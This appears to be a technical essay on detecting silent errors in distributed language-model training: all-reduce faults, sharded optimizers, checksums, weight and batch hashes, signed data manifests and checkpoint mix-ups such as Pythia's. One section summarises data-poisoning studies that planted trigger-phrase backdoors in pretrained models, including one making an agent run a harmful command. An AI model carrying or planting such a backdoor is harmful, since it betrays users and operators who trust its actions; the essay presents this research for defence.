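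An error in the second phase behaves differently, because rank 3 already has the right sum. Suppose 0.40 changes to 0.80 in transit from rank 3 to rank 0. Rank 0 stores the wrong value and forwards it, so the weight becomes 0.980 on ranks 0, 1 and 2 but 0.990 on rank 3. If each rank updates its own weights, the hashes differ, but a majority vote would identify rank 3, the only correct rank, as faulty. Majority votes are reliable only when the copies fail independently, and in a ring one rank's error spreads to its neighbours.

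Some networks add gradients in their switches, which reduces traffic, but each sum still comes from one place. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which connect machines, add gradients in their own arithmetic circuits and send the result back. When the machines connect to several switches, the switches generally form a tree, as De Sensi, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Flare*. Each switch adds the data from below and passes the result to its parent. The root computes the final sum and sends it down to every machine.

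*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's NVLink switches perform an all-reduce inside one machine. Each GPU requests the sums for its own part of the array. The switch fetches the values from all the GPUs, adds them and returns the result only to the requesting GPU, which then sends it back through the switch to the rest. *MSCCL++* (2025), which documents the GPU instructions for this, notes that the GPU reads each sum into a register before sending it out. A fault in the switch's adder or in that register would therefore give every GPU the same wrong sum.

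A direct all-reduce has no single owner, because each GPU sends its whole array to all the others and adds up what it receives. If rank 2 then adds wrongly, only rank 2 moves to 0.980. But Jiang, Su and colleagues note that this method scales poorly. With 16 ranks, each sends 15 full arrays, compared with fewer than two in a ring. Large gradients are therefore normally averaged with a ring, in which the ranks don't each compute their own full sum.

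### After the averaging

Under plain data parallelism, an error in the optimizer step stays in one copy of the model. If rank 2 computes 0.1 × 0.10 as 0.02, only its weight becomes 0.980, and the next comparison of weights can reveal the difference.

A sharded optimizer removes this protection. If rank 2 owns the example weight and computes 0.980, the all-gather gives all four ranks 0.980. *Canzona* (2026) notes that ZeRO-1, which works this way, has become a default choice in NVIDIA's Megatron library.

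An error can also enter when the owner rounds the new master weight to 16 bits. Every rank then computes the next step's gradients with a wrong weight. The master weight is still right, so the next all-gather replaces the wrong copies, but by then the gradients computed from them have influenced the optimizer state.

The averaged gradient is not the only value that the ranks share. DeepSpeed's source code has two others:

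- **The gradient norm.** Each rank adds up the squares of the gradients in its own partition, and an all-reduce combines these partial results. Suppose the clipping limit is 1.0 and the true norm is also 1.0, but a fault on one rank raises it to 2.0. Every rank then halves its gradients, and the example weight moves to 0.995.
- **The overflow flag.** With overflow checking on, each rank looks for infinite or invalid gradients, and if any rank reports one, all ranks skip the update. A false report on one rank leaves the weight at 1.000 everywhere.

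Under plain replication, each replica can compute the norm from its own full copy of the averaged gradients, so a wrong norm on one replica would affect only that replica, and its weights would differ from the others'.

### When copies can differ

In all these cases, a comparison reveals an error only if the error enters separately computed copies after the last shared value and before one copy overwrites the rest. A shared value is one that all the copies take from a single source, such as the averaged gradient or the clipping norm.

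Under plain replication, replicas last receive a shared value just before the optimizer step, and no replica's weights ever overwrite another's. Under a sharded optimizer, each update is calculated only once, so comparing replicas can reveal only errors in how the update was delivered or stored.

Under hybrid sharding, comparing groups tests the update only if each group updates its own full copy of the weights. *SS-HSDP* describes a variant that does not meet this condition, because its "outer ZeRO-1" gives each master weight a single owner across all the groups.

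A single owner inside a replica does less harm. Poolside trains with Muon, an optimizer that processes the gradient of a whole matrix at once. One rank in each sharding group gathers the gradient of a matrix, does the compute-intensive part of the calculation and sends the other ranks their pieces of the result. A wrong result spreads through that replica, but the other replicas do the same calculation separately, so its weight hashes will differ from theirs.

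### Comparing gradients or comparing weights

A check on averaged gradients runs too early in the step to detect an optimizer error. In the example, all four ranks hold the mean 0.10, and their gradient hashes match. Rank 2 then miscalculates its update, and its weight moves to 0.980. In the next step, rank 2 uses this wrong weight to compute a slightly different gradient, but the all-reduce gives every rank the same new average, so the hashes match again. The gradient check can run at every step without detecting the error, although comparing the weights once would reveal it.

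At Poolside, a bug in the checkpointing code inserted an extra conversion, which left one data-parallel rank with 64-bit versions of the optimizer's decay factors while the other ranks used 32-bit ones. The ranks then computed slightly different weights from the same averaged gradients. Comparing hashes of the weights revealed the drift, but hashes of the averaged gradients would still have matched.

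The gradient check still helps locate a fault. If the gradients differ after the all-reduce, the fault is in communication. If they match but the weights differ, the fault is in the optimizer step or in stored state.

### The GF11 simulator

*An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) describes a neural-network simulator for an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors. Each processor held the whole network and trained it on its own examples. In the first version, the processors then passed their weight changes around a ring, and each one computed the sum separately by adding every value that arrived to its own total.

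In that design, the last values the processors shared were the individual weight changes. Each processor then added them up and updated its own weights. If one processor had added wrongly, only its own weights would have been wrong. A weight change that was wrong before the exchange would still have reached every processor, as in a modern run.

Witbrock and Zagha foresaw that the copies of the weights could diverge. An arithmetic or memory failure could change a weight on one processor. The copies could also diverge without any fault, because each processor added the values in a different order and rounded differently. An exact hash comparison would therefore have raised false alarms on this machine unless every processor had added the values in the same order.

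They proposed occasionally averaging the "reasonable" values of each weight and sending the result to all processors. This stops drift, but it can also hide a fault. If three ranks hold 0.990 and one holds 0.980, averaging gives all four 0.9875, and they match from then on. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* proposes periodic re-synchronization for modern runs in which communication errors make workers drift apart. A team that uses either method should compare hashes before it synchronizes, because synchronizing erases the evidence of a fault.

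The separate sums were also slow. With 256 processors, the ring version processed 180 million connections per second, while a version that combined partial sums in a binary tree reached 753 million. In the tree version, processors shared some of the additions. With four processors, a wrong first addition on processor 2 would have corrupted the totals on processors 0 and 2 but not those on 1 and 3. Comparing the totals would have revealed the error, but the two-two split would have left no majority to show which totals were correct.

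For larger machines, Witbrock and Zagha suggested sending partial sums around the ring and then circulating the finished ones. This is essentially the modern ring all-reduce. It needs far less communication per processor, and a single processor completes each sum.

### A checksum for the reduction

A checksum can test the additions of an all-reduce without repeating them. It uses the fact that the order of summation makes no difference in exact arithmetic: adding the ranks' gradients and then adding up the elements of the result gives the same number as adding up each rank's elements first. For gradients g₀ to g₃ and a checksum c that adds up all elements of an array,

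c(g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃) = c(g₀) + c(g₁) + c(g₂) + c(g₃).

The table adds a second weight to the example.

| | First element | Second element | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rank 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Rank 2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Rank 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The ranks' checksums add up to 1.60, and so do the two elements of the summed gradient. If the all-reduce produces 0.80 for the first element, the summed gradient has a checksum of 2.00, which doesn't match the ranks' total. The method adapts an idea that Huang and Abraham published in 1984 for matrix multiplication. As *Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions in Practice* (2024) recounts, they compared the checksums of a result with separately computed predictions and flagged any difference above a threshold.

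Each rank has to compute its checksum before the all-reduce starts. The ranks should then exchange checksums with an all-gather and add them up separately, because a second all-reduce would again produce one shared sum. *The Life of a Token* (2026) points out that ZeRO-2, which shards gradients, runs the optimizer update between the reduce-scatter and the all-gather. The summed gradient therefore never reaches the other ranks, and each rank must check its own chunk before it updates the weights.

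Rounding limits how small an error the checksum can reveal. Suppose a chunk has a million elements like the first one in the table, and the program computes the checksums in high precision. If the ranks add gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding typically changes the total by about 0.00001, so an error of 0.40 is obvious. If they add in BF16, rounding changes it by about 0.8 and can hide the same error. Using a separate checksum for every thousand elements reduces the effect of BF16 rounding to about 0.03, which makes the error detectable again.

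*Algorithmic Based Fault Tolerance Applied to High Performance Computing* (2008) gives some reason to expect workable thresholds. It used floating-point checksums to recover a matrix multiplication after one of 484 processes failed, and reports that the checksums' rounding errors were typically no larger than those of ordinary numerical methods. *TTrace* (2025) compares a distributed training program with a reference version, and derives thresholds to distinguish rounding errors from software bugs. It found 11 known and 3 new silent bugs in Megatron. Its thresholds are for comparing whole tensors with the reference, so a team would still have to calibrate the checksum on its own healthy hardware.

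Exact checking is easier for whole numbers than for floating-point numbers. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) tested a probabilistic checker for distributed sums that added less than 5% to the running time, but left its extension to floating-point numbers open. For gradients, a team can check a small sample of blocks exactly. A rank that does not own a sampled block collects all the original values for it and adds them in the same order as the ring did, which should give a bit-identical result.

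A plain checksum also misses errors that cancel out. If a fault swaps the two sums, giving (1.20, 0.40) instead of (0.40, 1.20), the total is still 1.60. Multiplying the second element by 2 in every checksum exposes the swap, because the correct total is then 2.80 and the swapped one is 2.00. Random multipliers make accidental cancellation unlikely in general.

The checksum test cannot detect a gradient that was already wrong when its checksum was computed. If rank 2 starts with an incorrect value of 0.48, its checksum rises from 0.41 to 0.81, both sides of the equation come to 2.00, and the test passes.

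### Repeating a sample of updates

To check a sharded optimizer, a second rank can repeat some of the owner's updates. For a sample of weights, the owner saves the old master weights, the moments and the averaged gradients before the optimizer overwrites them. It sends these to the second rank, which runs the same optimizer routine. In the example, the second rank computes 0.990 from the old weight of 1.000 and the gradient of 0.10, which disagrees with the owner's 0.980. On the same type of chip with deterministic settings, the results should match exactly, so no threshold is necessary.

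In the run on 1,024 accelerators, the optimizer state is divided over 16 ranks, so each rank updates about 312 million weights. A random 1% sample contains about 3.1 million weights, and at 16 bytes per weight the rank has to send about 50 MB. If a fault corrupts one update in a million, about 312 weights are wrong in each step, and the sample has roughly a 96% chance of including at least one. For a single wrong update that never recurs, the chance is 1%.

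Repeating every update may also be practical. Poolside reduced its optimizer's share of the step time to less than 1%, so the extra arithmetic would be small, although saving and sending all the old state would take memory and bandwidth. With Muon, the sample must consist of whole matrices, because each new weight depends on the gradient of the entire matrix.

The owner can instead run the sample a second time itself. This avoids the transfer and catches intermittent faults, but a permanently defective circuit may produce the same error both times. Rerunning the sample on a second rank catches both kinds of fault. If the two ranks disagree, a third can repeat the calculation to show which one is wrong.

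Some systems already send gradients to a second party that could check the owners' updates. *Checkmate* (2025) delivers every averaged gradient once per step to a separate "shadow cluster", which maintains an up-to-date checkpoint. If the cluster's processors round the same way as the training accelerators, comparing its weights with the owners' weights would test every update without interrupting training.

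Repeating an update on a second rank shows only that the new state follows from the old state and the gradient. If either input was wrong, both ranks will compute the same wrong result. The second rank should also use its own copy of the learning rate and other settings, since it would otherwise reproduce a fault like Poolside's altered decay factors. The clipping norm needs a separate test, such as a second pass over each rank's partition. Reading 312 million 32-bit gradients takes about 0.4 milliseconds at 3 TB per second, but a second pass on the same chip misses a fault that occurs in both passes.

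### Comparing delivered weights with the owner's

Before the all-gather redistributes the weights, the owner can hash its new 16-bit weights and send the hash separately. Each receiver hashes the weights it receives and compares the result with the owner's hash. This resolves the case in which three ranks received a wrong value from a neighbour and outnumber the correct rank, because each rank checks against the owner's hash instead of relying on a majority. The same method works for the finished sums in the second phase of an all-reduce.

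The comparison has to wait until the new weights have arrived. According to *Canzona*, Megatron starts the all-gather only in the first microbatch of the next step. A program that hashes the receivers' weights right after the optimizer step would therefore compare old values with new ones. The program should check each group of weights after that group's transfer finishes and before a layer uses it.

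If the owner itself computed 0.980, the receivers' hashes will match its hash. Checking delivery therefore supplements the repeated update but cannot replace it.

### Running the same batch twice

Finding an error that enters before the averaging requires running the same batch twice, for example on two groups of replicas. Detectors that monitor optimizer statistics need less compute, but they can flag only updates that look unusual, and a gradient of 0.48 may be normal for some weights.

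The GF11 simulator had a diagnostic mode in which every processor trained on the same examples from the same initial weights, without communicating. The host computer then compared the total error of each processor's network and approved the processors that gave the most common result. In normal training, the program checked each total weight change and set it to zero if it was outside a plausible range.

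The diagnostic mode compared one number per processor, so it could have missed a wrong gradient that barely changed the total error. Hashing the gradients is stricter, provided the whole forward and backward pass is deterministic. Either way, the test covers only the batches that run twice, and an intermittent fault may not occur in either run. Two healthy chips will also compute the same wrong gradient if they start from the same corrupted weights or read the same damaged data.

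## Records and incidents: data, checkpoints and code that all replicas share

Replicas train on different text from the same stored corpus. They also share the software that reads it, the optimizer's settings and, after a restart, the checkpoint. Comparing replicas or running a batch twice doesn't reveal an error in these shared inputs. To detect one, a team has to compare the input with an earlier record of it or with a separate calculation of what it should have been.

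### Where the replicas' inputs meet

Before a run, engineers use a tokenizer to convert the text into numbers, one per token, and store them in files. During the run, a program draws sequences from several sources. Mixture weights set each source's share, and a random seed fixes the order. The program then divides the batch among the replicas, so a mistake in any earlier step affects all of them.

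At Poolside, a single service called Blender mixes the data sources and supplies batches to all workers. On each machine, a helper process fetches batches in advance and passes them to the training process through shared memory. An error in Blender can damage every replica's text at once. An error in one helper process damages only the text on its own machine, but gradient averaging spreads the effect to all replicas.

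One replica writes each checkpoint, and after a restart one replica reads it from storage and broadcasts the weights to the rest. Poolside has only one replica read the checkpoint because the storage service slows down or refuses requests when too many machines read at once. If a chip in the writing replica miscalculates an update shortly before a save, and the run restarts from that checkpoint, all replicas load the same wrong weight and the next hash comparison can't reveal the error. Comparing the replicas immediately before every save would catch the error and add little overhead.

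The code that replicas run can also come from one copy. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a tool that Argonne National Laboratory uses to pack the Python environment for its runs into an archive and copy it from machine to machine. Each machine that receives the archive then sends it to others, up to eight copies at a time. The archive reached 4,096 machines in 751 seconds. If it contains a faulty library, every replica runs that library. If one machine's copy is damaged, the machines that copy from it get the same damage, and they may make up several whole replicas.

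### A model trained on the wrong corpus

A well-documented data incident concerns Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023 for studying how models develop during training. EleutherAI trained one version of the models on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text, and the other on a 207-billion-token copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

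*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model out of its results because the published checkpoints might not match the order of the training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a likely explanation using a test they had designed to prove that one model derives from another. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so if a model predicts sequences better the later they come in a particular ordering of a corpus, it has probably trained on that corpus in that order. The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable over many thousands of sequences. EleutherAI's documentation lists pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but the test strongly indicated that it was trained on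 the full Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) retrained the model from its initial weights on each corpus in turn and measured how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the full Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. The full Pile came closer in every setup that Li tried with both. For a 70-million-parameter control model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, which matches that model's label.

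Li could not reproduce the weights bit for bit. The original run used 64 GPUs and Li had at most 16, so the program had to add up the gradients in a different order. Li therefore calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". This evidence leaves little doubt when combined with the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses an entirely different method.

A log with a hash of each batch would have revealed the mistake at the first step. All Pythia sizes used the same data order and batch size, so this model's first batch should have had the same hash as the first batch of any other model trained on the deduplicated text. Without such a log, outsiders took about three years to find the mistake, using statistical analysis.

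### Checkpoints with the wrong contents

The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia also had faulty checkpoint files. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia sizes and hashed every weight file before using it. Training changes the weights, so no two checkpoints of a model should have the same hash. But for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model, the one trained on the full Pile, files labelled with different training steps were identical. Xun notes that checking file sizes or whether the files loaded would not have revealed the problem.

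Li compared all five releases of the model:

| Release | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | no noticeable fault | no noticeable fault |
| 3 | every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from release 1 | same fault |
| 4 | every checkpoint is the same | no noticeable fault |
| 5 | two file formats repeat the fault of release 4; a third holds the deduplicated model's weights for each step | no noticeable fault |

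These faults are in the published files, and the training itself may have been fine. But a run that restarts from such a file loads the wrong weights into every replica. A checkpoint from much earlier in training would cause an obvious jump in the loss, but one from a few hundred steps away might not. A file hash computed after the mix-up would not help, because each file is an intact set of weights. The hash has to be tied to a training step when the program saves the checkpoint.

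The "deduplicated" files in releases 4 and 5 are intact too, yet they probably contain a model trained on the wrong text.

### Wrong settings and unsuitable defaults

Settings can be wrong in every replica without visible harm. EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite to correct a few hyperparameter discrepancies, according to the model card for *Pythia-6.9B*. Benchmark scores did not differ between the old and new versions, so testing the finished models would not have revealed the discrepancies either.

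The last layer of a language model turns each token's vector into scores for the possible next tokens. When Poolside trained Laguna M.1, tensor parallelism split this layer across accelerators, which summed the gradients for its inputs in BF16 because the software defaulted to the gradients' own number format. As activations grew, rounding in this sum became the main source of numerical error and destabilized training. Poolside fixed the problem by summing the gradients in 32-bit arithmetic. Every replica used the same default, and the engineers found the cause by investigating the instability.

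The other problem involved padding, filler tokens that made up about 5% of the training tokens. The router treated them like real text. Because all padding tokens looked the same to the router, it sent them to the same expert at once, which could overload it. Poolside added an option to skip padding for its next model.

Poolside's earlier bug with the optimizer's decay factors was easier to find because it affected only one data-parallel rank. If the checkpointing code had converted the factors on every rank, the weight hashes would have matched.

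### How much harm a few documents can do

Accidental damage to a few documents probably has little effect on a model that trains on billions of tokens. Data poisoning, in which someone writes documents to change the model's behaviour, can have a larger effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many such documents are needed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

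They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

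The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

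Souly and colleagues acknowledge that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and that they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another. The attack succeeded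 more often in larger models.

They also tested the weaker trigger with less poisoned text. At 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, the command still appeared for 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and for none without it. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poisoned text gave a lower figure, 0.8%, so both numbers are uncertain. Still, 2,500 documents had far less effect here than 250 did in the gibberish experiment, so 250 may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want.

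A replica check cannot detect any amount of poisoning, and ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to detect it either. Hu and colleagues found that after the first stage, the poisoned models' average score was within one percentage point of a clean model's at every size.

### Hashes in public datasets

Many public datasets, especially of images, are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. The contents can change after the curator compiles the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined 13 such datasets and found that only two provided cryptographic hashes of the files. Neither had an official download program that verified the hashes, and nearly all third-party programs ignored them.

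Some datasets included hashes that did not cover the exact contents of each image. One edition of LAION-5B, a collection of several billion images, included a hash of each image's web address and caption but not of the image itself. COYO-700M included perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a website resizes or recompresses an image. But someone can also deliberately alter an image without changing its perceptual hash.

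Websites often change files for harmless reasons, and a strict hash check rejects those files too. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M had changed noticeably by August 2022. They examined a sample of several thousand websites and found no sign of malice. A downloader that rejected every changed file would have lost at least 45% of the dataset.

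A training team can avoid this conflict by hashing its own copy after downloading it. From then on, nobody has a legitimate reason to change the files, so any mismatch deserves an investigation.

### A signed manifest for the training data

Once the data is ready, a program starts the record by computing a SHA-256 hash of every token file and writing it to a manifest, along with the file's length, the source of its text, and the hashes of the tokenizer and the preparation code. The person responsible for the data then signs the manifest digitally. Only the holder of the private key can create the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Without a signature, a faulty script or an intruder that replaces a file could also replace its hash undetected.

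The tokenizer belongs in the manifest because token IDs have no meaning without it. If a team prepares its files with two different tokenizer versions, the same ID may stand for different words in different files, and every file will still match its hash.

The manifest is small compared with the data. Poolside drew its training text from about 27 trillion distinct tokens. At four bytes per token, they take up 108 TB, or 108,000 files of 1 GB each. A manifest with one 100-byte entry per file would be about 11 MB.

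Next, the program has to verify the data where the training process consumes it, because checking the files only in storage misses errors in the data service, the network and the helper process. But a file's hash can only verify the whole file, while a training program usually reads short sequences from many files in random order. One solution is to hash smaller blocks. With 1 MB blocks, the hashes for 108 TB take up about 3.5 GB, but to verify one 4,096-token sequence (16 KB), the program has to read about 60 times as much data as it needs. With sequence-sized blocks, it reads nothing extra, but the hashes take up more than 200 GB.

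### A log of every batch

Verified files can still produce a wrong batch, for example if the program uses the wrong seed or mixture weights. A batch log can help detect such errors. At each step, every replica hashes the token IDs of each sequence just before the model uses them. The replicas exchange these hashes, arrange them in the order of the whole batch, and hash the list. The training program logs this final hash with the step number. Because the order doesn't depend on how the batch is split among replicas, the log stays comparable if the run restarts with a different number of replicas.

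A second program then works out independently what each batch should have been. It uses the seed, mixture weights and signed manifest to determine which sequences belong to the step, reads them from the original files and computes the hash. If the two hashes differ, the individual sequence hashes show which sequences are wrong. The second program must not get its data from the same service as the trainers, and ideally a different engineer should write it, since otherwise both may contain the same bug.

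The log can also reveal errors for which all the files are correct:

- After a restart, the data loader begins at the wrong position, so the run repeats or skips text. Foreman lists the loader's position and the state of the random-number generator among the things a checkpoint must contain.
- All replicas start with the same seed and read the same sequences. With four replicas, the run then learns from only a quarter of the text it should see in each step. The weights stay identical, but the same sequence hashes appear four times.

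This check needs little compute or storage. Poolside's smaller model, Laguna XS.2, was trained on batches of 24 million tokens, or 96 MB. If a processor core can hash 1 GB per second, one core needs about a tenth of a second per batch, and a real run would divide the work among hundreds of machines. A run of 30 trillion tokens has 1.25 million such batches, so the log of final hashes takes up 40 MB. The second program needs no accelerators and can work ahead of the run, so the trainers can compare hashes before each step and stop before a wrong batch affects the weights.

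All this requires that the choice of text never depend on timing, such as which source responds first. Foreman's rule is that the same seed, files and mixture weights must produce the same batch on every rank in every run, and he warns that downloading web data again breaks this rule.

A related check has worked in practice. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using volunteers' computers to generate the answers the model learned from. To stop volunteers from choosing easy problems, the software selected problems using a seed derived from the computer's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions. A verification program then repeated the selection from the seed and checked that the volunteer had used the right problems. Repeating the selection takes much less computation than repeating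 the training, which is also why an independent reader is practical for pretraining.

### Checking checkpoints

A team could have every replica read the checkpoint from storage separately and compare the results. This would catch errors in reading or transmission but not in the stored file, and it would cause the heavy traffic that Poolside wants to avoid. Checking against a manifest of hashes covers all three kinds of error and still allows a single read. One replica loads the checkpoint and broadcasts it, and every rank hashes what it receives and compares the result with the manifest.

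Jaghouar and colleagues used this method to deliver new weights to the volunteers' computers. Each computer downloaded the checkpoint in pieces from relay servers, assembled it and computed its SHA-256 hash. If the hash differed from the one the training machines had published, the computer discarded the checkpoint and waited for the next one.

NVIDIA's Megatron library has a similar manifest, a file called integrity.json, and loading with verification fails if that file is missing. But the library hashes files already in the checkpoint directory, so if a file was damaged during writing, the manifest records the hash of the damaged version. It is safer for each rank to hash its part of the state in memory before the save begins. The manifest should also have a signature or a copy elsewhere, since it is stored in the same directory as the files it describes.

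Megatron saves only rank 0's copy of the state that all ranks have in common. It can first check that the ranks agree. That check would probably have caught a discrepancy like the one in Poolside's decay factors if those were part of the common state.

Each entry should include the name of the run and the training step, and the program should reject a checkpoint whose hash matches that of an earlier one. These two rules would prevent mix-ups like those in the Pythia releases. Verification adds little time at restart. According to Foreman, a checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model is 232 GB and takes about a minute to load. If 256 processor cores each hash 1 GB per second, verifying it adds about one second.

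### Pinning code and settings

For code, the record is a set of hashes of the source code, installed libraries, compiled GPU routines and configuration file. Each rank computes these hashes at startup and compares them with a signed list. Comparing the ranks only with one another would reveal an outdated library on one machine, but not a wrong version installed on all of them. Someone who tampers with the code on every machine may also alter the program that computes the hashes, so this check mainly protects against accidents.

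A team also has to decide whether a new version should go on the list. Argonne trains with a modified version of a public library and merged 46 updates to it within seven weeks, any of which could have changed the sequence of random numbers. After each merge, the team runs 50 training steps with deterministic settings. If the loss, gradient norm or peak memory use doesn't exactly match an earlier run, the engineers search for the change responsible.

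This test detects unintended changes but not bugs that were already in the earlier version. Poolside's BF16 sum would have passed it every time. Finding such a fault requires comparing the code with different code, such as a simple reference version of the model in 32-bit arithmetic. Even then, 50 steps may be too few, because the rounding errors at Poolside became serious only as the activations grew.

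### Where the data came from

If a file already contained poisoned text or came from the wrong corpus when the team hashed it, it will still match its hash. The team therefore needs to know where the text came from and review it before signing the manifest. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening for poisoned documents. They expect screening to miss some, because a filter has to find nearly all of a very small number of documents that can look like ordinary prose.

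Good records limit the damage when a team later finds a bad document in its training data. Poolside can trace any token in its training files back through filtering and deduplication to the source document, and any checkpoint back to the run that produced it. If a batch log also keeps a hash of each sequence, a team can look up the first step in which the bad document appeared and restart from the last checkpoint before it, with the document removed. For a run of 30 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, those hashes take up about 234 GB, roughly as much as one checkpoint of Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model.

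## Published reports: the comparisons that training teams run

Technical reports and software documentation describe several comparisons that teams run, or can run, during training. Some of these sources also list the errors a check caught, but they cannot show how many it missed, because an error that leaves all copies identical produces no mismatch.

### Weight hashes at Poolside

Poolside trained Laguna M.1 on 6,144 H200 GPUs arranged along pipeline, replica, sharding and tensor dimensions. Each replica spans the pipeline, sharding and tensor dimensions, so only the replica dimension holds repeated copies. The tensor dimension has size eight, the same as the number of GPUs that share each set of experts, so the sizes of the other three dimensions multiply to 768. For example, there would be 12 replicas with 4 pipeline stages and 16-way sharding, or three with 8 stages and 32-way sharding.

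The training program periodically compares weight hashes across the replica dimension only. GPUs within one replica can also hold duplicate weights, such as the attention weights under sequence parallelism, but the program does not compare those copies with each other.

According to Poolside, the hashes mainly catch silent corruption from defective GPUs. In its example, a single machine produced wrong arithmetic during one run, which drove the norm of the whole gradient to a peak of around one million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to smaller activations. After the engineers isolated the machine, training went through a short correction period and continued.

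Poolside does not say whether a hash mismatch or the gradient norm first revealed the faulty machine. A norm of one million means the gradient itself was wrong, which weight hashes cannot reveal. The hashes could have exposed the machine only if it also made mistakes in the optimizer step. A defective circuit may well cause both kinds of error, but the optimizer takes up very little of Poolside's step time.

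The earlier runs are probably more worrying. Poolside stress-tests every machine before admitting it to the cluster, so this one had presumably passed. It then contributed to several runs before anyone removed it.

The evidence is clearer for software bugs. The hashes exposed data races, in which two operations use the same memory without waiting for each other, and faults in collective communication. They also exposed several sources of non-determinism in the Muon optimizer. Muon adjusts each gradient matrix through a series of matrix multiplications called Newton–Schulz iterations. It therefore computes more sums than AdamW, a widely used alternative, so there are more places where the order of additions can vary. Each replica does this work separately, so any variation shows up in its weight hashes. The engineers fixed the problem by selecting deterministic routines.

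A hash can reveal very small differences, such as the one caused by the bug that gave one rank 64-bit decay factors. In 32-bit format, a factor of 0.95 becomes about 0.949999988. A discrepancy of that size would be invisible in a loss curve, and Poolside expects that without the hash check, such bugs would have appeared as slow drift that is hard to trace.

### Megatron's check is off by default

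NVIDIA's Megatron library can compare weights using SHA-1 hashes, but only if a team sets the interval between checks. NVIDIA's *Training Loop Configuration*, which documents the Megatron Bridge interface, gives the default interval as "None". NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* matches this setting to an option in the older Megatron-LM program, and Fixstars' *List of Megatron-LM Acceleration Options* gives the same default for that option. A team's use of Megatron is therefore no evidence that it compares weights. An assessor should ask for the configured interval and the log of results.

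The function compares only the model's weights across data-parallel replicas, not the optimizer state. According to NVIDIA's reference page, it hashes all parameters in the model, but the page does not explain how the function treats experts, which need a comparison within their own group. A team can test its version on a small model by changing one value in one copy of an expert's weights and checking whether the function returns false. The team also needs to run the function on an unchanged model, because a comparison across the wrong group would return false there too.

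### What happens to a copy that differs

When two hashes differ, the program can stop the run or repair the odd copy and continue. PCCL, Prime Intellect's communication library, repairs the copy. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training over the public internet, where computers can join or drop out at any time. Each computer sends a hash of its state to a coordinating program. If a computer's copy is out of date or differs from the others, the coordinator has it download the data from a computer whose copy is current.

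In Keiblinger and colleagues' example training loops, this shared state includes the optimizer state as well as the weights, so the comparison covers more than Megatron's. The hash function runs on the GPU. In their tests it gave the same result on GPU generations from the GTX 980 Ti to the B200, and a CPU version also gives that result. For a toy model with 100,000 parameters, hashing and synchronizing took about 1.2 milliseconds with all the processes on one computer.

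The simplest of these loops uses ordinary data parallelism and runs a comparison at the start of every step. If one computer miscalculates an update, PCCL replaces that computer's weights before they can affect the next gradient.

Comparing copies of the model helps less with DiLoCo, which reduces communication by letting each computer train alone for many steps before the group averages the resulting changes. The copies differ by design during those steps, so a mismatch doesn't indicate an error. By the time the copies should match again, any error from those steps has already entered the average, including optimizer errors that a comparison could have revealed under ordinary data parallelism.

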